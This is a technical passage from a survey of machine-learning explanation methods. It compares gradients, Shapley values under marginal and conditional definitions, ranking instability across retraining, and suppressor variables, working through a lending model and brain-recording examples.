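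Srinivas and colleagues found the expected pattern in networks trained on CIFAR10. With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As the penalty increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell and sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed. With a very large penalty, both sensitivities and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at intermediate penalties, where the networks were accurate and robust to off-manifold noise. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why this happens in deep networks, but the pattern offers a plausible reason for the earlier finding that the gradients of robust networks highlight features that distinguish the classes.

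Robust training and projection can lead to the same numbers, but projection changes only the explanation, while robust training produces a different model. That model's plain gradient correctly describes its response to changes in one feature, including changes that move the input off the manifold.

Later measurements are mixed. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a classifier's training data. For normally trained classifiers, the gradients were only slightly better aligned with the manifold than random vectors, and this did not change as the classifier became more confident about the reconstructed face. The alignment looks worse than in Bordt and colleagues' result, but the conditions were different. Peng and colleagues used gradients of an error measure at artificial images,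 and their manifold came from an image generator trained on other faces.

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports better alignment inside a network trained on CIFAR10. During training, the derivatives with respect to a hidden layer's activity came to line up with the main directions in which that activity varied. The proposed reason is that, as in the linear model, each update adds multiples of past activity to the weights, so only the random initial weights contribute anything outside the span of that activity. However, this result concerns hidden layers rather than input pixels, and the main directions of variation are only a flat approximation to the manifold. Together, the measurements suggest that ordinary training makes gradients less arbitrary than Anders and colleagues' theorem allows, but leaves a large part of them undetermined by the data.

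### Retraining and the order of features

If part of the gradient depends on random starting weights, training the same network again can change its explanation. People often use explanations to rank features, so a change in order may matter more to them than a change in the numbers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with each other, can have all of the following properties:

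- Faithful: if a model's attribution for one feature is higher than for another, the ranking places that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The text below uses "tie-free" instead of "complete", because this sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of path attributions. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning than usual here. A faithful ranking must match the attributions, even if the attributions describe the model poorly.

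The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher attribution and another model gives the second a higher one. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and free of ties. Because it has no ties, it places one of two such features higher, say income above debt. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model gives debt the higher attribution, and a faithful ranking must place debt first for that model, which is a contradiction. The models 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ illustrate the Rashomon property when the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. They agree on every applicant, but the derivative with the larger absolute value is the one for x₁ in the first model and the one for x₂ in the second.

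The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The assumption doesn't require the two models to be accurate, so the theorem matters in practice only if accurate models disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the features in a model then swaps their attributions but leaves its average error the same, so for every model that gives one feature the larger attribution, an equally accurate model gives it to the other.

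Correlation between inputs is not enough to make accurate models rank them differently. With a correlation of 0.8 and plenty of data, every accurate linear model of the lender's scores has derivatives close to 2 and −1, and so ranks income first. Caraker and colleagues found the same thing when they trained 50 tree-based models on a dataset of 569 breast tumours and counted how often two models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders. This flip rate was 48% for the perimeter and area of the largest cells, which had a correlation of 0.98, but 2% for another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance.

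### Which results need more assumptions

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The impossibility theorem needs only the Rashomon property, but many of their other results depend on additional axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

For models built from a sequence of decision trees, for instance, Caraker and colleagues derive that the leading feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of an equally useful feature, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The derivation assumes a formula for the number of times the trees split on each feature, and that a feature's attribution is proportional to this number. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted factor is 5.26, but in trees six levels deep the measured ratio of splits was 1.90. They advise treating such results as order-of-magnitude predictions. They give no general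 formula for neural networks, where the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

The claim that random training will produce both orders equally often also depends on two conditions beyond the basic theorem. The training procedure must treat the two features alike, and exact ties must have zero probability. Caraker and colleagues describe their argument for the second condition as informal.

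### Experiments with neural networks

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on the same tumour data with different random seeds and computed attributions with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for the tree-based models. The average flip rate was 28%, and for perimeter and area it was 40%.

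KernelSHAP samples randomly, which might have caused some of these flips. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes this source of variation, which is present even when the model is fixed, from the variation that retraining adds. Caraker and colleagues tested for the effect of sampling by explaining one fixed network 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of pairs then had a flip rate above 10%, and perimeter and area never changed places. With four times as many background samples, the share of pairs above that rate fell to 4%. Most of the instability therefore did not come from KernelSHAP's sampling.

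Some of the instability came from the data split, because in the general setup each seed also changed which tumours were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues fixed both sets for the tree-based models, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They report no such control for the neural networks, so 87% probably overestimates the effect of retraining alone. The 435 pairs include every pair of features in the dataset, whether strongly correlated or not, so collinearity may not explain all the flips.

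These experiments used Shapley values, and there is less evidence here about gradient methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) does cite a 2022 finding that integrated gradients also varies when the same architecture is retrained with different seeds. Melamed and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect plain gradients to vary too, since the off-manifold part of the gradient changes with the starting weights.

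### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' solution, DASH, is to train many models and average each feature's absolute attributions across them. If two features are interchangeable, their expected averages are equal, so DASH reports a tie. Features that differ clearly in importance keep a stable order.

Suppose the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and training is equally likely to produce 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the same as the projected gradient, because the off-manifold parts cancel. DASH takes absolute values before averaging, so those parts can't cancel, and the average is (1.5, 1.5). Both methods give the two features equal importance, but taking absolute values first makes them look three times as influential.

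Averages over a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal. If two features are interchangeable, two independent averages will disagree about their order half the time, however many models go into each. We therefore need a rule for when a difference is small enough to count as a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and treat the pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96.

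For features that differ slightly, averaging can eventually find the order, but it may take many models. If Δ is the difference between their expected attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another, the number of models needed for an error rate of 5% is about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ².

For perimeter and area in the tree-based models, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. The measured flip rate was 45% for both single models and averages of 10, and 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, possibly because only 50 models were available. If no average used the same model twice, every average of 50 was identical.

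A stable ranking has to allow ties, and how much they matter depends on why someone wanted the explanation. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about tumours loses little by learning that two of them are interchangeable. A ranking that changed with the random seed would have been misleading. But an engineer can't learn from a tie which of the two measurements a particular network uses, and that could matter if one of the instruments fails.

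### The model or the data

Caraker and colleagues describe a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for their rejection. When the model is trained with one random seed, the reason given is low income, and with another it is a high ratio of debt to income. They regard this as a compliance risk and suggest naming the two jointly. However, the two seeds produce different models, and each explanation may be correct for its own model. Two auditors who apply the same method, computed exactly, to the same deployed model will get the same attributions.

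The question "What does this model compute?" is about one function, including its outputs for inputs that never occur in the data. The plain gradient describes how that function responds to small changes. Tangent projection describes what all models that agree on the data have in common, and averaging describes what a training procedure tends to produce. If the lender deploys the model x₁, debt plays no part in any applicant's score, but tangent projection and averaging can both attribute as much to debt as to income. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own attributions next to the average, with a warning that the ranking of correlated features might change after retraining.

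## Should a feature get credit for what usually accompanies it?

If the lender deploys the model x₁, debt has no effect on anyone's score, but someone who knew only an applicant's debt could still predict the score, because debt and income are correlated. Researchers disagree about whether debt should get credit for this. They have debated this most fully for the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

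### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Like the Shapley–Shubik method, the Shapley value adds the members one at a time, credits each with the resulting rise in earnings, and averages over all possible orders. In an explanation, the features are the members, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Two features can join in two orders, which gives

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

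φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

where ∅ is the empty set. These add up to v({1, 2}) − v(∅), so the Shapley value satisfies completeness. It is the only division that also satisfies the symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms, applied to v instead of the model.

That uniqueness result takes v as given. A network needs a number for every feature, so someone has to decide what its output is when a feature is missing. The two usual answers both average over possible values of the missing features, but they draw these values differently:

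- The marginal expectation, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], draws the missing features from the whole dataset, whatever the values of the known ones.
- The conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws them only from cases that share the known values.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), v(∅) is 0 and v({1, 2}) is 1 in both versions. They differ when only one feature is known. In the marginal version, an income of 1 goes with average debt, so v({1}) = 2, and a debt of 1 goes with average income, so v({2}) = −1. The Shapley values are then

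- income: ½(2 − 0) + ½(1 + 1) = 2
- debt: ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = −1

In the conditional version, an income of 1 goes with an average debt of 0.8, and the other way round, so v({1}) and v({2}) equal the total derivatives, 1.2 and 0.6. This gives

- income: ½(1.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.8
- debt: ½(0.6 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.2) = 0.2

The marginal values equal the integrated gradients. The total derivatives add up to 1.8, more than the score, because each includes part of the other feature's effect. Averaging over the two orders brings the sum back to 1.

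Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the weights are β₁ and β₂, the conditional value of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The first term is the marginal value, and the second transfers credit between the features, sometimes with odd results. An applicant with average income and a debt of 1 has a score of −1. The marginal version attributes all of this to debt, but the conditional version attributes −0.8 to income and −0.2 to debt. Income gets a large negative share although it is exactly average, because people with that much debt usually earn more than average.

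### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

For the model x₁, the same formula gives 0.6 to income and 0.4 to debt at (1, 1), although the model does not use debt. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v and not to the model. Learning an applicant's debt changes the conditional expectation of the score.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. They left body mass index out of their linear model but included it in the explanation. The conditional version gave it credit, and gave less credit than before to the features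 the model did use.

Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a model not use a certain feature. The model does not use it, but the conditional version still gives the feature a large attribution, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model responds to it. Chen and colleagues think the same behaviour could help detect bias, since a model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it through correlated ones. They add that a simple check of the correlations can also find such proxies.

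### The case for intervening on the inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is right because explaining a model is a causal question with a known answer. The paper distinguishes an applicant's real income from the number that someone types into the model. Real income and real debt may influence each other or share a cause, and we may not know which. But the typed numbers cause the output and do not cause each other. To find the effect of one typed number, we set it to the applicant's value and leave the others alone.

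In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means setting X to x, as opposed to observing that it equals x. For a model's inputs,

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal expectation. Setting some inputs breaks their correlation with the rest, while the rest keep their correlations with each other. The argument needs no causal knowledge about applicants.

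Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability ½, and a model that returns the first. When both features are 1, the output is ½ above its average. The conditional version attributes half of this excess to the second feature, while the marginal version attributes none of it to that feature.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley explanations, defined missing features by the conditional expectation. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximated it by the marginal expectation, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal expectation the correct definition, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the approximation.

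This history still causes confusion. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Sarpong and Commey list the marginal version as KernelSHAP's default. Two analysts could therefore report different "SHAP values" for the lender's applicant, one giving (2, −1) and the other (0.8, 0.2).

The causal argument applies to the model, not to the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that changing one input while holding the others fixed identifies the direct causes of an outcome only under strict conditions. The model must match the true probabilities, the features must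 include every direct cause and no consequence of the outcome, and the data must show all the dependencies that the causal structure implies. Some results still hold when causes are missing but have stand-ins among the features, though with false positives.

### The case against impossible inputs

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start instead from the idea that v should be our best guess at an applicant's score when we know only some of their features. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, KernelSHAP's assumption that the features are independent is a mistake.

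Aas and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on simulated data, including a linear model of three normally distributed features. It did well when the features were independent, but once the correlation exceeded 0.05, all of their alternatives had smaller errors. This shows that the marginal expectation is a poor estimate of the conditional one. It cannot show which expectation is the right target, because they defined the true Shapley values by the conditional expectation. For a linear model, the marginal values are the exact answer to Janzing's question at any correlation.

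A more serious objection is that the marginal version may use impossible inputs, because it takes the known values from one case and fills in the missing values from another. Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal version, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the lender's data, applicants at (1, −1) are about 85 times rarer than applicants at (1, 1), but the marginal average for an income of 1 gives debts of −1 and 1 the same weight.

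In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show how the marginal version can go wrong. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the marginal version now gave sex an average attribution of zero. The conditional version gave similar explanations for both networks.

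The zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex alone would not change the prediction. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether men and women with typical records for their sex get different predictions, because the network could get nearly the same results from features correlated with sex.

In another of their experiments, the features that make a case unusual are known in advance. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual cases, identified every outlier. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter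 of the outliers at low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often.

The problem arises because the marginal version compares the outlier with an average over many artificial outliers, although we want to know how it differs from ordinary cases. Frye and colleagues blame the model's behaviour away from the data, but the forest seems to be working properly here, because a combination of readings from a "0" case and a "1" case is an outlier. So a model that generalises well would not remove this problem.

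### Models that agree on the data

The conditional version uses only real inputs, so it gives the same attributions to any two models that agree on all of them. This removes the freedom described in the previous section. If every applicant's debt equals their income, knowing either feature is enough to determine the score, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 for all three of the lender's models, and each feature gets 0.5.

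| Model and data | Marginal: income, debt | Conditional: income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂, correlation 0.8 | 2, −1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| x₁, correlation 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 2x₁ − x₂, all data on x₁ = x₂ | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁, all data on x₁ = x₂ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, all data on x₁ = x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues extend this to models whose predictions are close on average over the data. The conditional attributions of such models are also close, but their marginal attributions can be far apart. This matters to the researchers' employer, a US financial company, because lenders retrain their models from time to time and have to give reasons for refusing credit. Even so, the researchers recommend the marginal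 version for explaining the model itself and the conditional version for scientific questions about the data.

They also propose giving credit to groups of features. If the features in each group are independent of those in the other groups, the two versions give each group the same total. Income and debt together get 1 under both versions. This removes the disagreement, but the total doesn't show how credit is divided between income and debt, which a rejected applicant may need to know.

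The stability of the conditional version has a drawback. Frye and colleagues show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional attributions come to depend only on how well the features predict the outcome. They tested this with a model that used ten yes-or-no features, such as ecstasy use and mushroom use, to predict whether people had taken LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. The first model's conditional attributions agreed with these gains. This is useful to someone studying drug use, but if every accurate model gets nearly the same explanation, the explanation reveals little about how a particular model works.

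### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on what someone wants to explain. The marginal version is "true to the model", while the conditional version is "true to the data". They support this with one experiment for each purpose.

The first used records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and, in that order, replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages over all applicants. A useful explanation should rank highest the features whose change would lower the predicted risk most. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default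 much more than following the conditional one.

This result is almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when someone moves that feature to the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the connection, so the experiment is better read as an illustration than as a test. For the lender's applicant, the marginal value of debt is −1, and reducing debt to the average would raise the score from 1 to 2. The conditional value is 0.2, which wrongly suggests that the debt is helping. But advice based on marginal values assumes that the applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same, and some of the features a lender records can't be changed.

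The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, so it may drop a gene that affects the response and keep a correlated one instead. Ranking genes by their conditional values found more of the 40 genes at every position in the list than ranking by marginal values did, and both did better than a random order.

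The conditional version did better here because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so shares weight among correlated genes. The elastic net's marginal values recovered more true genes than the lasso's did. A biologist can therefore choose a model that represents correlated genes more evenly and then explain that model faithfully. Neither approach can prove that a gene causes the response, since a gene can get credit just for being correlated with one that does.

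### Problems with both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal version depends on what the model does with unrealistic inputs. The conditional version requires modelling how all the features are related, and its results depend on which features the analyst includes.

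Suppose the lender's data list income twice, as a yearly figure and as a monthly figure. No applicant's score changes, but three features now share the credit. The conditional value of debt falls from 0.2 to 0.07, while each income column gets 0.47, so income's total rises from 0.8 to 0.93. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether they count a sensitive feature and its exact proxy as one feature or two.

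Estimating the conditional expectation is also difficult. The simplest way is to average over the cases in the data that share the known values. But if no two applicants have exactly the same income or debt, either feature alone identifies the applicant. Every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. They could avoid it by averaging over similar patients, but the attributions then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

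Frye and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) that if this network fits its training data as well as possible, it reproduces the same flawed average. Restricting the network's flexibility can prevent this. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops another estimator, and the work on tabular foundation models uses networks built for tables of data.

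Yeh and colleagues also argue that someone can manipulate even perfectly calculated conditional values by changing a model's outputs where data are rare. This is compatible with Miroshnikov and colleagues' stability result, which concerns averages over all inputs. A change that affects few applicants hardly alters the average, but it can alter the explanations for applicants like them.

Several researchers have proposed compromises, but none has ended the disagreement. Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that accounts for both the model's output and the density of the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) still intervenes on inputs, but only within the data manifold. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) favours replacing the conditional expectation with a different kind of projection that accounts for the dependence between features.

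Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. If income influences debt, we can credit income with the whole change that follows from learning it, which is 1.2, and debt with the remaining −0.2. If debt influences income, debt gets 0.6 and income gets 0.4. The averages of these two divisions are 0.8 and 0.2, the conditional Shapley values. They therefore combine two causal stories that cannot both be the whole truth, and neither may be true. (Causal and asymmetric Shapley values use outside knowledge to choose between the orders, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) does for gene data.)

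This is a good reason not to read 0.8 as the effect of income, but it does not show that the conditional version is wrong for every purpose. Predicting a score from debt alone involves no claim about causes, and neither does using the Shapley value to divide up the improvement in that prediction.

Other problems have nothing to do with correlation. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the feature gets an attribution of 2. The output is at its maximum there, so increasing x would lower it, though someone might take the positive attribution to mean the opposite. The derivative at x = 1 is 0, which correctly indicates that a small change in x will make almost no difference.

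### Where gradients stand

Partial derivatives hold the other inputs fixed, so saliency maps and path attributions are both marginal methods. For additive models, expected gradients and marginal Shapley values are identical. When features interact, the two methods can divide the credit differently, as in the glove example, but neither gives a feature credit for correlation alone.

Janzing and colleagues' argument therefore supports gradients as descriptions of a model. The objection about impossible inputs is weaker against gradients, because a saliency map depends only on the model's behaviour very close to a real input, whereas a marginal Shapley value may depend on the output for an applicant unlike any in the data. But the problem remains even close to a real input, as Anders and colleagues showed by manipulating such maps.

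Frye and colleagues' census experiment suggests that gradients can miss discrimination. If a network responds to features correlated with sex but not to sex itself, its partial derivative for sex is zero, even if its predictions for men and women differ as much as before. To detect this kind of indirect dependence in the lender's model x₁, we would have to compare scores across groups of applicants or supply the correlation separately. With a correlation of 0.8, the total derivative for debt is 0.8, although its partial derivative is 0.

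## Does a large gradient mean that a feature is informative?

An informative feature can have a partial derivative of zero, as debt does in the model x₁. A model can also respond strongly to a feature that, by itself, contains no information about the outcome. Such a feature can still improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature, in which case statisticians call it a suppressor variable.

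### How an uninformative feature gets a large gradient

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up a brain signal s mixed with the heartbeat d, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a saliency map that uses absolute values gives both channels the same score, although x₂ contains no brain signal.

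The total derivative for x₂ is 0, because when the heartbeat rises by one unit, both channels rise by one unit and the output changes by 1 − 1 = 0. For x₁, the total derivative depends on how much of x₁ is heartbeat noise. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and have equal variances, the heartbeat accounts on average for half of any rise in x₁, so the total derivative is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

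An uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ in the first channel but have the same average in the second. The noise in the first channel tends to be −2 times the noise in the second, so the best linear classifier cancels it by adding twice the second reading to the first. The correlation with the class was only 0.04 for the second channel alone, compared with 0.83 for the first and 0.92 for the classifier's combination of the two.

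Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, point out that the noise largely determines the direction of the gradient. Suppose the second channel also picks up half of the brain signal, so that x₂ = 0.5s + d. The best model is then 2x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is twice as long but points the same way, and the derivative for the second channel is −2 even though that channel now rises with the signal. Suppose instead that the second channel picks up no signal but twice the heartbeat, so that x₂ = 2d. The best model is then x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the gradient points in a new direction although the signal has not changed.

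*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression through collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated causes once we know their common effect. The brain signal and the heartbeat are unrelated, but both raise the first channel's reading. If that reading is 3, a heartbeat of 1 means the signal is 2, and a heartbeat of 2 means it is 1. The heartbeat is therefore informative about the signal only in combination with the first channel.

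Debt can be a suppressor in the lender's model too. Suppose the score 2x₁ − x₂ perfectly predicts the outcome, and income and debt have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The total derivative for debt is then −1 + 2(0.5) = 0, so debt alone does not help predict the outcome. But twice an applicant's income equals the score plus the debt, so the model has to subtract the debt to recover the score.

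### From weights to patterns

A linear model's weights specify how to combine the features to get the output. Haufe and colleagues distinguish them from the model's activation pattern, which describes how strongly each feature varies with the output. For a model with weights w and one output, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(f),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The entries of Σw are the covariances between each feature and the output. Dividing by the variance of the output gives the slope of a regression that predicts the feature from the output. Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only way to write the features as a pattern times the output plus noise that is uncorrelated with the output.

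When the correlation is 0.8, as in the lender's original data, Σ is the matrix by which Lamboni's method multiplies the gradient. The product Σw is therefore (1.2, 0.6), the total derivatives for income and debt. The variance of the score is 1.8, and dividing Σw by it gives the pattern (0.67, 0.33). Applicants whose score is one point higher have, on average, 0.67 more income and 0.33 more debt.

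The entries of Σw equal the total derivatives here because both features have a variance of 1. In general, a feature's covariance with the output is the slope of the output on that feature times the feature's variance. For the two brain channels, if the signal and the heartbeat each have a variance of 1, Σw is (1, 0) and the total derivatives are (0.5, 0). The suppressor's value is 0 in both. Weights are proportional to patterns when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which rarely happens in brain recordings.

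Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 recordings each, with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression models to tell two classes apart and compared the weights with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights and at most 0.76 with one, while the converted patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The models gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were consistent enough across datasets to pass a significance test.

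They also found a difference between patterns and weights in a real five-minute recording of a resting person. The electrical field of a single source in the brain should explain the map of a simple brain rhythm. For five such rhythms, the field of the best single source correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. Brain researchers still use the conversion, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

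In the simulations, the covariance between each channel and the class label recovered the signal as well as the patterns did, and calculating it doesn't require a model. For ordinary least squares regression, the covariance and the pattern give the same map up to scale. The pattern of an accurate linear model therefore largely describes the data, which complicates the case for using patterns to explain the model.

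### Which methods give a suppressor credit?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out exact formulas for many explanation methods on one small problem. The first feature is a class label of −1 or 1 plus noise, and the second is only noise. The noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear classifier are in the ratio

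1 : −c s₁/s₂,

so the second feature has a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated.

The gradient consists of these weights, so it gives the suppressor credit. So do integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values, unless the suppressor equals its baseline or average value. (The printed formula for integrated gradients wrongly uses squared feature values, but this does not affect the conclusion.) LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, approximately recovers the original weights. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, change both the suppressor and the informative feature.

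Conditional Shapley values also assign the suppressor a nonzero value, although they take the correlation into account. For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, learning the debt first leaves the expected score at 0. Learning the income first raises it to 1.5, and then learning the debt lowers it to 1. Debt's Shapley value is the average of the two changes it causes, 0 and −0.5, which is −0.25.

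| Method | Income, debt at correlation 0.8 | Income, debt at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| Total derivatives and Σw | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.5, 0 |

Four methods gave the suppressor exactly zero: the pattern; the M plot, whose slope is the total derivative; FIRM, the standard deviation of the M plot's values; and a Shapley value that divides up the variance explained by a single fitted model. If an analyst instead retrains the model for each set of features, the Shapley value gives the suppressor credit, because adding the suppressor improves the predictions.

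Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to their use of correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole reason, because conditional Shapley values use the correlations too. The successful methods also measure each feature's association with the output or the outcome separately, regardless of what the feature adds once other features are known.

### PatternNet and tests with planted suppressors

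Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks. Their method, PatternNet, treats each unit as a linear model, estimates its pattern from the training data, and runs the usual backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights. A second version, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. For the two brain channels, multiplying the weights (1, −1) by the pattern (1, 0) gives (1, 0). In VGG16, an image classifier, the learned patterns captured more information about the units' outputs than the weights did. This suggests that a large part of what the weights do in deep networks is also to cancel noise.

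*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) compared explanation methods on simulated images in which the pixels containing the signal were known. There were 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels, at each of five signal strengths. The images had the same layout as those in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, with a distractor but no signal in the upper right. A good explanation should rank the pixels that contain the signal above the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME and the methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6. The pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1 at the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost always right.

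The scoring rule favoured these four methods because it counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, and for a linear model the pattern measures this association almost directly. A method that identified exactly the pixels the classifier used would have lost points for including the suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues infer that these explanations depend mostly on the statistics of the training data.

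PatternNet has done less well on non-linear tests. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes an alternative called PatternLocal. PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation to the model around one input, such as the gradient or LIME's fitted model. It then calculates the pattern of that approximation, giving more weight to training cases near the input.

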